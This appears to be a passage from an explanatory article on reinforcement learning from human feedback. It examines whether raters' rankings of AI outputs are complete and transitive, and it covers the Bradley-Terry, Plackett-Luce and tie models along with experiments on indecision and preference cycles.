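# Completeness and consistency of human preference rankings over large sets of AI outputs

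## How human rankings are used to train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs, which can be text, images, code or sequences of actions. A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and has human raters (also called labelers or annotators) judge which of its outputs are better. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, to those judgments. The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number as a score. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that score well.

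Raters mostly compare outputs instead of grading them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that people can't put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably tell which of two responses is better. Many projects have a rater rank several outputs at once. This assumes that the rater has a view on every pair of outputs in the list and that these views are consistent with one another, and neither assumption is obviously true.

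### From one ranking to six comparisons

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool sweater, and the chatbot produces four answers. Answer A is correct and short. B is correct but gives the method only after three paragraphs on the history of wool. C is friendly but vague. D recommends bleach, which ruins wool. A rater ranks them from best to worst as A, B, C, D.

Training usually splits this order into pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, and C over D. A list of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs. For each pair, the reward model scores both answers, and training adjusts the model so that the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. After training on many thousands of prompts, the reward model can score answers that no rater has read.

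A rater who puts B above C and C above D may never have compared B with D, but her ranking still places B above D. If she had judged the six pairs among A, B, C and D one at a time, without ties, she could have given 2⁶ = 64 different sets of answers. Only 24 of these match a ranking, because there are 24 ways to order four things. The other 40 all contain a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A developer who asks for a ranking cannot record those 40. This is convenient for training, but a single ranking contains no evidence about whether the rater's judgments of separate pairs would have formed an order.

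### Complete and transitive preferences

The vocabulary for describing preferences comes from philosophy and economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) starts from two relations, "better" and "equal in value to". A rater strictly prefers A to B if she judges A better. She is indifferent if she judges them equally good, as she might with two versions of an answer that differ only in using "sweater" or "jumper".

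Preferences are complete if, for any two outputs, the rater prefers one or is indifferent between them. The wool rater has complete preferences over her four answers if she can make this judgment for all six pairs. Two outputs are incomparable for her if she neither prefers one nor judges them equal. For example, a rater might read two funeral poems by a chatbot, one consoling and the other blunt about the loss, and be unable to call either one better while still denying that they are equally good. Incompleteness can also be more ordinary. The encyclopedia entry describes a person choosing among five objects who knows that she likes A best, so she doesn't need to decide how the other four compare, although a ranking task would require her to.

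Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has a cycle. Her preferences among the three are complete, since she has one for every pair, but no ranked list can represent them. Conversely, a rater who prefers A to D and has no other preferences has transitive preferences that are far from complete.

When preferences are both complete and transitive, they form a weak order, which allows ties, such as A first, B and C tied, and D last. If no two outputs are tied, the order is strict, like the original A, B, C, D. A forced ranking task accepts only a strict order, so it allows no ties or abstentions.

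### Why one score per output needs both properties

A score represents a rater's preferences if A's score exceeds B's exactly when the rater prefers A, and the scores are equal exactly when she is indifferent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no such score exists unless the preferences are complete and transitive. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so no pair of scores can mean "cannot compare". If the two funeral poems get different scores, the reward model ranks one above the other when the rater does not. If they get the same score, any output that scores higher than one must also score higher than the other, but the rater may prefer that output to only one of them. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would need a score for A that is larger than itself.

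For a finite list, completeness and consistency are also enough to guarantee that scores matching the ranking exist. Each output's score can be the number of outputs on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If A ranks first, B and C tie, and D ranks last, then A scores 4, B and C each score 3, and D scores 1.

Real judgments come from many people and contain error, so theorists usually work with the share of judgments that favor each output. In that setting, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, a loop in which each output beats the next in more than half of the judgments. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists several projects that proposed alternatives to the standard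 model because of this limit.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the idea that a single reward determines human preference a strong assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) judges current alignment procedure "flawed from the start", because the usual data collection makes people state a preference, with no way to report that two outputs are incomparable. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert discusses the 1947 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which derives a single utility function from completeness, transitivity and two further axioms, and concludes that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. Yet Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the standard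 scoring model as a useful approximation that often works well. The two positions are compatible, because a score that gets a few pairs wrong can still steer training on the rest. The effect depends on how many pairs it gets wrong and which ones, and the theorems do not determine either.

### The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models

Since raters make mistakes and disagree, developers do not require the scores to reproduce every judgment. They use a model in which scores set probabilities. The standard one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the chance that output A beats output B as

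$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where r is the score. Only the difference between scores counts: add 10 to every score and no probability changes. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Bradley-Terry is therefore stricter than a plain order. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time, because the differences between their scores add up. Raters whose majority judgments contain no cycle could still fail this requirement, for example by preferring A to C only 75% of the time.

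The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to whole rankings. It treats the rater as picking the best output from the full list, then the best of what remains, and so on down. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets it out for a user's ranking of K answers, the probability of the ranking is a product of these picks:

$$P(y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}$$

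Here y₁ is the output ranked first, y₂ the one ranked second, and so on. With two outputs, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

If three outputs have scores A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, the exponentials of their scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The chance that the rater picks A first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.665. With A gone, the chance that she picks B next is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.731. C is then certain to come last. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is therefore 0.665 × 0.731 × 1 = 0.486, while the probability of the reverse, C, B, A, is 0.024. In this model, A is 2.72 times as likely as B to be the rater's first pick, whether or not C is on the list. Economists call this assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it could easily be false for people.

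A developer can train a reward model directly on Plackett-Luce probabilities. According to Lambert, the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss of this kind. Alternatively, the developer can split the ranking into pairs and apply Bradley-Terry to each. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which concerns rankings of behavior in simulated environments, points out that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking. Splitting treats the pairs as separate observations even though they came from a single ranking. In the three-output example, if the three pairs were independent comparisons, the chance of getting A over B, B over C and A over C would be 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471, close to the Plackett-Luce figure. But independent comparisons would also produce a cycle 12.7% of the time, which is impossible in a ranking.

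### InstructGPT

That caused a practical problem in the best-known early use of rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and judged outputs, and the reward-model dataset covered some 33,000 prompts. Earlier work on summaries had trained reward models on comparisons of two outputs. The InstructGPT team asked raters to rank four to nine outputs at a time and gave speed as the reason. A ranking of four yields 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. Collecting 36 comparisons as separate pairs requires showing raters 72 outputs instead of nine, though 36 pairs from one ranking carry less information than 36 separate judgments.

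Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training comparisons too closely and doing worse on new ones. They traced this to repetition. Each output in a list of K appears in K−1 pairs, so at K = 9 the same text could contribute to eight updates in one pass. Reward models can overfit with little repetition, and Lambert reports that training for one pass is still the most common practice.

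The fix was to keep all of a prompt's comparisons together as one batch element, so that they contribute to a single update. The loss function, the quantity that training reduces, was

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the output the rater preferred, y_l the other one, D the set of comparisons, θ the parameters of the reward model, and the binomial term the number of pairs, K(K−1)/2. The expression inside the brackets is the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of what the rater chose. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a rater's A, B, C give losses of 0.313, 0.313 and 0.127 on the three pairs, an average of 0.251. Had the reward model scored the three in the opposite order, the average would be 1.58. Dividing by the number of pairs stops long lists from dominating: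 as Lambert explains, a prompt with more outputs would otherwise add more to the total loss merely because it generates more pairs. Batching also saved computation, since the reward model processes each of nine outputs once instead of running 36 times. Ouyang and colleagues reported much better accuracy on held-out comparisons after the change. Still, the loss remained a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs. Grouping the pairs dealt with the repetition and left the assumptions about raters as they were.

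InstructGPT's raters gave each output a quality rating from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the outputs for the prompt, using an interface that encouraged ties between outputs that seemed similar in quality. The raters therefore supplied weak orders, but the team dropped the ties before training, and the reward model learned only from the strict preferences. *WebGPT* (2021), on an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web, instead kept ties as "soft 50% labels". The loss for such a label is smallest when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie pulls the scores together.

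Neither project had a separate label for incomparability. Under InstructGPT's instructions for its final evaluations, when two outputs were untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters had to judge which was more likely to hurt someone and mark them as tied if that was unclear. A tie in such data can therefore mean "equally good" or "I can't tell", and nobody can determine afterwards which was meant.

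Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, produced none of the training data and agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high given the complexity of the task and compare them with 73% agreement between researchers in an earlier summarization project. Raters choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time, so the margin over chance is smaller than the raw figures suggest. The reward models did about as well as the people, predicting the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time.

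Agreement rates also depend heavily on the task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which used four-way comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. Random picks among four options would agree 25% of the time, so this is not clearly worse than InstructGPT's 72.6%.

All of these figures measure agreement between different people, and they don't show why people disagree. Raters who share the same preference order but make independent mistakes on about 16% of pairs would agree 72.6% of the time, and so could raters who make no mistakes but have different preferences. Ouyang and colleagues also didn't break the figures down by list size, though their lists ranged from four to nine outputs.

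Whether a person can order a list of outputs depends on three things, which a ranking dataset like InstructGPT's does not separate. The first is whether she has a preference, or a considered judgment of equality, between every two outputs. To test this, a researcher has to let her decline a comparison and record that separately from a tie. The second is whether her preferences fit one order. Testing this takes separate judgments of pairs, because a ranking cannot show a cycle. The third is whether the length of the list changes her answers, so that she puts A above B when she sees only those two but not when she sees them among seven others. Testing this requires showing the same pair in lists of different lengths. A rater can do well on one of these and badly on another. She might have a firm view on every pair but prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or she might order four answers flawlessly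 but skim the middle ones when given nine.

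## When raters have no preference between outputs

A forced ranking always looks complete because the interface accepts only complete rankings. Suppose a rater prefers output A to output D and has no other preferences among four outputs. Twelve of the 24 possible orders put A above D, and she must submit one of them. Whichever she submits, the dataset gains six pairwise preferences, and the reward model trains on all six alike, even though she holds only one of them. The other five might reflect the order of the outputs on her screen, their length, or nothing in particular.

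Researchers who measure well-being face the same problem. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show that when people's preferences are incomplete, any procedure that produces a complete ranking requires a substantive choice about how to order the incomparable cases. In a ranking task, the rater makes that choice and has no way to report doing so.

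### Four kinds of hesitation

A rater who hesitates between two outputs may be indifferent, or she may find them incomparable, as with a consoling funeral poem and a blunt one. She may also lack knowledge. If a chatbot gives two conflicting answers about whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood-pressure drug, she wants the correct one but can't tell which it is, though a pharmacist could. Finally, she may have had no view until she was asked, and then formed one from whatever stood out, such as the bullet points in one answer. The next day she might notice the tone instead. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace this last idea to the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences while answering instead of retrieving them.

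A forced ranking records all four as ordinary preferences, but a developer would want to handle them differently. A tie is good evidence that two outputs deserve the same score. When a rater doesn't know enough to choose, the developer needs a better-informed rater, but that wouldn't help with the poems. A made-up judgment looks firm, but the rater may give a different answer if asked again.

### The small-improvement test

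The usual way to tell indifference from incomparability is to improve one of the options slightly. Suppose a rater has no preference between a consoling poem and a blunt one, but prefers the consoling poem once a clumsy line in it is fixed to the original version. If the original and the blunt poem were equally good to her, she would also prefer the corrected poem to the blunt one, since anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. If she still can't rank the corrected poem above the blunt one, she finds the original and the blunt poem incomparable, not equally good.

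Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, illustrates incomplete preferences with a consumer who has no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges. For this consumer, giving up two apples for four oranges is clearly better than giving up two apples for three oranges. But the consumer may be unable to compare either trade with giving up two oranges for three apples.

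The test has two weaknesses with real people. First, a rater can easily see that a corrected line improves a poem when the two versions are side by side, but miss an improvement of that size when comparing two very different poems. She might then fail to prefer the corrected poem even though she valued the originals equally. Second, ignorance gives the same result as incomparability. Correcting a typo in one of the ibuprofen answers won't make the rater choose it if she fears that it is the dangerous one. So if the improvement is large enough to notice and still doesn't settle the comparison, the researcher can rule out a tie, but not ignorance.

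### Aumann's doubt about completeness

Economic theory usually assumes that preferences are complete. The game theorist Robert Aumann made one of the best-known objections in 1962, when he called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman). He thought other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality, because he saw no reason why a rational person must have a definite preference between every two lotteries. If he was right, a rater who can't rank the two poems has not made a mistake that better training would fix.

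Whether people's preferences are incomplete depends partly on what counts as a preference. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) propose that a preference must persist over a reasonable period and through irrelevant changes of context. By that definition, a person who picks x on some occasions and y on others has no preference between them. An obvious objection is that she may have a preference but express it with random error.

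Cailloux and Destercke reply that the changes are systematic. In one experiment they review, people considered two programs for a polluted beach: a full cleanup for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When asked to choose directly, 48% of 104 people picked the full cleanup. Another 170 people instead filled in a missing value to make two programs equally attractive, and only 12% of them gave answers implying they preferred the full cleanup. This is good evidence that people don't simply have a fixed preference that they report with noise. It is weaker evidence that they have no preference, since they might have a definite view under each way of asking. Experimenters have to let people decline to choose to get more direct evidence.

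### Experiments that let people decline

In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) gave 282 people in a laboratory at St Andrews choices among six bundles, each of two £10 gift cards for shops, cafés or restaurants. Everyone saw 50 menus of two, three or four bundles and could select as many as they liked from each. Half could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

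Each participant started with £2.40. At the end, the computer drew one of her menus at random, and she took home a bundle from it. She kept the full £2.40 if she took a bundle she had selected earlier, but only £1.20 if she took one she had passed over. If she had deferred, she kept £2.10. If she had selected the whole menu, she kept £2.40 but received a random bundle.

An indifferent person has no reason to pay 30 pence to defer, because she can select all the bundles she likes equally for free. A person who can't compare the bundles may prefer to pay 30 pence rather than risk losing £1.20 if she changes her mind. Deferring brought no new information. People often had to scroll down to find the option, so they are unlikely to have chosen it by accident.

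Gerasimou then searched for the preferences that best reproduced each person's 50 answers under three rules:

- **Utility maximization:** preferences are complete, and the person selects everything that ties for best.
- **Undominated choice:** preferences are incomplete, and she selects everything that no other item on the menu beats.
- **Dominant choice:** preferences are incomplete, and she selects an item only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu. Otherwise she defers.

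The measure of fit gave partial credit. If a rule predicted that someone would select bundles a and b, selecting only a counted as half an error, and selecting only c counted as a full error.

Gerasimou excluded nine people who had always deferred or always selected everything, leaving 273. Utility maximization came within 10% of a perfect fit for 34% of them, and an incomplete-preference rule did so for another 22%. Nearly 80% of this combined 56% were indifferent between at least two bundles. Nearly two-thirds of those with incomplete preferences showed both indifference and indecision, on different pairs of bundles. The other 44% of participants fitted none of the rules closely, so the true share with incomplete preferences could be well above 22%. Gerasimou suggests that some of this 44%, about 10% of all participants, accepted any bundle that was good enough or liked leaving the outcome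 to chance.

Letting people select several bundles would not by itself have separated ties from incomparability. Under dominant choice, two bundles are tied if the person always selects or rejects them together, and incomparable if she never selects either when both are on the menu. Under undominated choice, she never defers, and any answers that fit a person with ties also fit a person who has no ties but can't compare those bundles. A ranking interface with a tie button but no way to abstain has the same problem.

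Forcing people to choose also seems to make their answers less consistent. Costa‐Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with real goods in which some people had to choose and others could defer at a small cost. When people who could defer did choose, their choices were generally more consistent, and dominant choice explained their behavior better than ordinary utility maximization did. Gerasimou found a similar gain in consistency. Some of this gain may come from people skipping the hard comparisons, but raters must answer those too in a forced ranking.

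People can defer a choice for reasons other than incomparability, though. In the dissertation *Towards a positive economic theory of indecisiveness*, people could choose between a sure gain and a simple lottery or postpone the choice, and those who strictly preferred to postpone counted as indecisive. Someone might postpone because she expects to know her tastes better later, which is closer to a lack of knowledge than to a settled inability to compare.

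Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, used a method that can detect both missing preferences and cycles in the same person, without letting anyone decline to choose. They analyzed the choices of 154 people from an earlier experiment and 168 from one of their own. Each person made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out, and prices changed every round. Suppose someone buys portfolio x in one round, when y would have cost less, and buys y in another round, when x would have cost less. Nobody who has complete preferences and prefers more money to less would do both, so the researchers count this reversal as a failure of completeness. If a person's choices contain a longer loop but no such reversal, they count the loop as a failure of transitivity. With only two accounts, any data that fail one test also fail the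 other, so the experiment needed three.

Of the 154 people in the earlier experiment, only 20 (13%) made choices free of both failures. Most of the others came close, since shrinking every budget by 10% in the calculation removes all the inconsistencies for at least 68% of the 154. But a reversal doesn't necessarily show a missing preference, because a person with complete preferences who slips or changes her mind between rounds produces the same data. Gerasimou's deferrals are more direct evidence, because people accepted a cost to make them.

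Missing preferences are also hard to find in data that developers already have. Cajueiro and Ribeiro show in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that when researchers can't control the sets of options people choose from, testing whether the choices fit an incomplete preference becomes computationally hard and may even require an infinite dataset.

### Summaries, photographs and an "I don't know" box

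All of those experiments concerned gift cards, goods or money. The closest evidence on AI outputs comes from *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which Ou, Mayer and colleagues wrote in 2022 and released in October 2026. Their 360 online participants gave feedback to an optimizer that adjusted either a language model that summarized news articles or a program that enhanced the colors of photographs. Each person worked on three articles or three photographs. After four screens of outputs, the optimizer began using a participant's answers to choose what to show next. Participants could then stop once they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 screens.

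Ou and colleagues compared six interfaces, with 30 people per interface for each type of task. Participants did one of the following:

- rated a single output on a slider
- chose between two outputs, with ties allowed
- rated every output in a list on its own slider
- ranked a list without ties
- ranked a list with ties allowed
- placed the outputs in a list on a scale from terrible to excellent, with ties allowed

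Every interface also had an "I don't know" option.

The lists seem to have held about four outputs, since the coefficients in the statistical models convert to about 67 seconds per list of summaries and 17 seconds per summary. A pair of summaries took about 40 seconds, or 19 seconds per summary, and the difference per summary was not statistically significant. Photographs took less time, about 22 seconds per list (5.5 per photograph) and 7 seconds per pair (3.4 per photograph). Pairs were significantly faster per photograph, so Ou and colleagues' claim that lists did not increase the time per item holds only for summaries.

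They also report that people expressed more ties in lists than in pairs, but for summaries, people tied a smaller share of the pairs in lists. The coefficients imply about three tied pairs per article when people ranked a list with ties allowed, and about 1.8 when they saw two summaries at a time. A list of four contains six pairs, so each list offers six times as many chances to tie. Since a typical participant saw about seven screens per article, she tied roughly a quarter of the pairs she saw on their own, roughly 7% of the pairs in ranked lists, and about 17% on the terrible-to-excellent scale.

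When ranking summaries, people who could not mark ties ticked "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could, roughly once per article instead of once every six articles. With photographs the rate about doubled, but this difference was not statistically significant. The two groups worked on the same articles, so they probably met similar numbers of incomparable pairs, and most of the extra "I don't know" answers were probably ties that people had no other way to report. Developers who offer only a tie button or only an abstain button will confuse ties with missing preferences.

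Ou and colleagues did not investigate why people answered "I don't know", so we can't tell from the study how many of the remaining answers came from real incomparability. Some participants may have lacked knowledge: 59% described themselves as novices in color enhancement or as having no expertise. Others may not have wanted to read four summaries of the same article. In the two list interfaces that allowed ties, participants rated the usefulness of the "I don't know" option below 40 out of 100 on average.

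### Unstable scores and unnoticed swaps

A researcher can also look for missing preferences by asking the same person twice. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two existing datasets of scores from 0 to 100, counting two scores as inconsistent if the same person scored similar items at least 15 points apart. People scored chatbot responses in PRISM, while the 100 people in PluriHarms scored how harmful prompts were, not AI outputs.

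By this standard, 20% of 683 pairs of scores in PRISM were inconsistent, as were 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because in four of its seven pairs of prompts, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs that differed only in wording, 17% of people's scores moved by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

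Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave clearly different scores to identical responses to the same prompt. They classified 25 of them (57%) as "non-attitudes", meaning scores with no opinion behind them, and 14 (32%) as preferences constructed on the spot. One person scored the same routine chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

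The 57% is a share of cases the researchers chose for their inconsistency, so it does not estimate how many ratings overall reflect no real preference. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of the content. They count instability about a greeting as a non-attitude, but instability about a contested question as a constructed preference. More importantly for rankings, scores can change without changing preferences between outputs. A person who scores everything 30 points lower on a bad day still puts the outputs in the same order.

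A rater's choices can vary and still express a preference. If she picks A over B on 75% of occasions, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of 1.1 points, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference is often right. They object to training on her choices when she has no preference, or when her answer depends on the wording or the presentation order, because a reward model should not learn those effects.

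A 50–50 split is especially ambiguous because the Bradley-Terry model treats it as a tie whatever its cause. The small-improvement test can help distinguish a tie from incomparability. If two outputs are tied and an edit raises one output's score by half a point, that output should win 62% of the time. If the outputs are incomparable, the split may hardly move. The practical difficulty is that a researcher needs about 130 judgments for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 62% win rate from 50%.

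Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness, which is the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the response the participant had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. For each participant, four of these pages showed the rejected response instead. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

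Wu concludes that the result challenges the assumption that raters have stable preferences. But participants saw the substituted response on its own, so the experiment also tested their memory and their willingness to object. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the justification fitted the response the person had originally chosen, so they apparently still remembered their reasons. Another 71 justifications were too vague to trace to either response.

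In the remaining 42 cases (21%), people defended the response they had rejected. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. This suggests that people held their original reasons weakly. But a person can prefer one output and still find merits in another, and nobody in the experiment had to choose again. The 91% figure is also not an error rate for preference data, since nobody swaps the answers in ordinary data collection.

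### Models of ties and abstentions

The Bradley-Terry model allows only a win or a loss. The statistician Roger Davidson added ties in 1970. If π is the exponential of an output's score, Davidson's model gives

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}$$

where ν controls how common ties are. Setting ν to zero gives back the Bradley-Terry model. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper had published a different extension in 1967:

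$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \theta\pi_B}, \qquad \theta \geq 1$$

B's chance of winning has the same form with A and B exchanged, and whatever probability remains goes to a tie. In this model the rater perceives the difference between the outputs with some error and reports a tie unless the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, the logarithm of θ. With ν = 1 and θ = 2, both models make a tie as likely as a win for either side when the scores are equal, but ties fade faster in the Rao-Kupper model as A pulls ahead:

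| A's lead in score | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins | Rao-Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% |
| 2 | 66.5% / 24.5% / 9.0% | 78.7% / 15.0% / 6.3% |
| 4 | 86.7% / 11.7% / 1.6% | 96.5% / 2.6% / 0.9% |

In both models a tie is most likely when the scores are equal, so recording a tie pulls the two scores together, much as WebGPT's soft 50% labels do. This is correct if the rater is indifferent between the outputs, but not if the rater finds them incomparable. Suppose the rater prefers the corrected consoling poem to the original and declines to compare either with the blunt poem. If the developer records both abstentions as ties, the best fit places the blunt poem's score halfway between those of the two consoling versions. The reward model then ranks the blunt poem above the original and below the corrected version, though the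 rater has neither preference.

Dropping the abstentions avoids that error but can distort the data in another way. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on the patients' age, drinking and number of young dependents. Over 15 questions, 60 people had to choose a patient, while 62 others could instead leave the decision to a coin flip. The people who had to choose gave 83% of their votes to the more popular patient in each question. Those who could flip a coin cast 581 votes for the more popular patient and 74 for the other, and asked for 275 coin flips. Ignoring the coin flips puts the more popular patient's share at 89%, and counting each flip as half a vote for each patient puts it at 77%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both treatments on statistical grounds.

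If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who wanted a coin flip would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time had they been forced to choose. Indifferent people would have split more evenly, so many of them probably leaned one way but didn't want to decide.

McElfresh and colleagues model indecision as an answer with its own score, and the higher the score, the more likely a person is to give that answer. In one version, people are indecisive when the options are close in value, and this version is Davidson's model in different notation. In other versions, they are indecisive because both options are bad, because both are good, or because each option is better in a different respect.

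The version based on conflicting features comes closest to incomparability, because a small improvement to one option barely changes how often the rater picks it. An option's score is its smallest advantage over the other on any feature, which is negative if it is worse on at least one. Suppose answer A is 2 points more accurate than B but 2 points less friendly. Each answer then scores −2. If indecision scores 0, the rater abstains 79% of the time, compared with 33% for two identical answers. Making A more accurate by another half point raises its chance of being picked from 10.7% to just 11.1%. Davidson's model does not reproduce this pattern. With ν = 1, adding the same half point to one of two tied answers raises its chance of winning from 33% to 42%.

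A developer can use such a model only if raters record abstentions separately from ties, preferably with a reason. The reason matters because an abstention should lower both scores if the rater thinks both answers are very bad, but leave them unchanged if she can't follow the chemistry.

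## Why preferences can form cycles

A submitted ranking can't contain a cycle, even if the rater's preferences do. So a developer who finds no cycles in a ranked dataset has learned nothing about whether the raters are consistent.

Splitting a ranking into pairs cannot produce a cycle, because every pair keeps the ranking's order. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), for example, experts ranked three reports at a time, and the researchers assumed transitivity to turn each ranking into three pairwise results.

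Pairwise comparisons can reveal a three-way cycle only if a rater judges all three pairs among three outputs. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared answers that six AI models wrote to each of 20 prompts. The researchers arranged the six answers in a circle and paired each with its two neighbors, which takes six comparisons per prompt instead of 15. This design never includes all three pairs from any group of three answers, so it can't reveal a three-way cycle. It can reveal only a cycle through all six answers, which a rater who flipped a coin for every pair would produce on 3% of prompts. If the same rater flipped a coin for all 15 pairs, about a quarter of the 20 possible groups of three would form cycles.

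One rater's judgments can form a cycle for at least three reasons. She may overlook small differences that add up, let different attributes decide different pairs, or make random mistakes. The examples below use outputs scored from 0 to 10 on accuracy, clarity and length, where a high score for length means the answer is about the right length.

### Small differences that add up

Suppose a rater cares three times as much about accuracy as about either clarity or length. Answer A scores 8, 4 and 4 on the three attributes, B scores 7, 6 and 4, and C scores 6, 6 and 6. Their weighted totals are 32, 31 and 30, so if she noticed every difference, she would prefer A to B and B to C.

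Now suppose she overlooks any one-point difference. Between A and B, she misses A's one-point lead in accuracy, sees that B is clearer, and picks B. Between B and C, she misses B's one-point lead in accuracy, sees that C is a better length, and picks C. Between A and C, she notices A's two-point lead in accuracy. That lead is worth six points to her, while C's advantages in clarity and length are worth only four, so she picks A. She has chosen B over A, C over B, and A over C, although her values are consistent throughout.

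*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) models mathematically how preferences can form cycles. If a person ignores differences below some threshold on each of several attributes and then combines the remaining differences, her preferences can be intransitive even when the exact values would rank the options consistently.

When outputs differ on only one attribute, a threshold produces inconsistent ties instead of cycles. If A, B and C differ only in accuracy, at 8, 7 and 6, the rater calls A and B equal, calls B and C equal, and prefers A to C. No set of scores can match those three answers. Forbidding ties can turn this inconsistency into a cycle. The rater then has to guess on the first two pairs, and a quarter of the time she will guess B over A and C over B, which forms a cycle with her real preference for A over C.

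### Different attributes for different pairs

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning methods, explain cycles in human preferences by the fact that different attributes can dominate different comparisons. Consider these three answers:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 |

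A rater who compares each pair on the attribute where they differ most will pick B over A on length, C over B on clarity, and A over C on accuracy. If she instead picked the answer that wins on more attributes, she would get the opposite cycle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. If she added up the scores, each answer would total 18 and she would rate all three equal. None of these rules is foolish, and a rater who applied either of the first two perfectly would produce that rule's cycle every time.

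Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, gives a similar example in which an annotator prefers sentence A to B and B to C for grammar, but C to A for fluency. Amidei doesn't count this as true inconsistency, because the annotator answered two different questions. On this view, the problem is a vague criterion such as "overall quality". But a reward model usually has to learn overall quality, so a developer can't avoid the problem by asking only about grammar. The instructions would have to tell raters how to weigh grammar against fluency.

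### Random error

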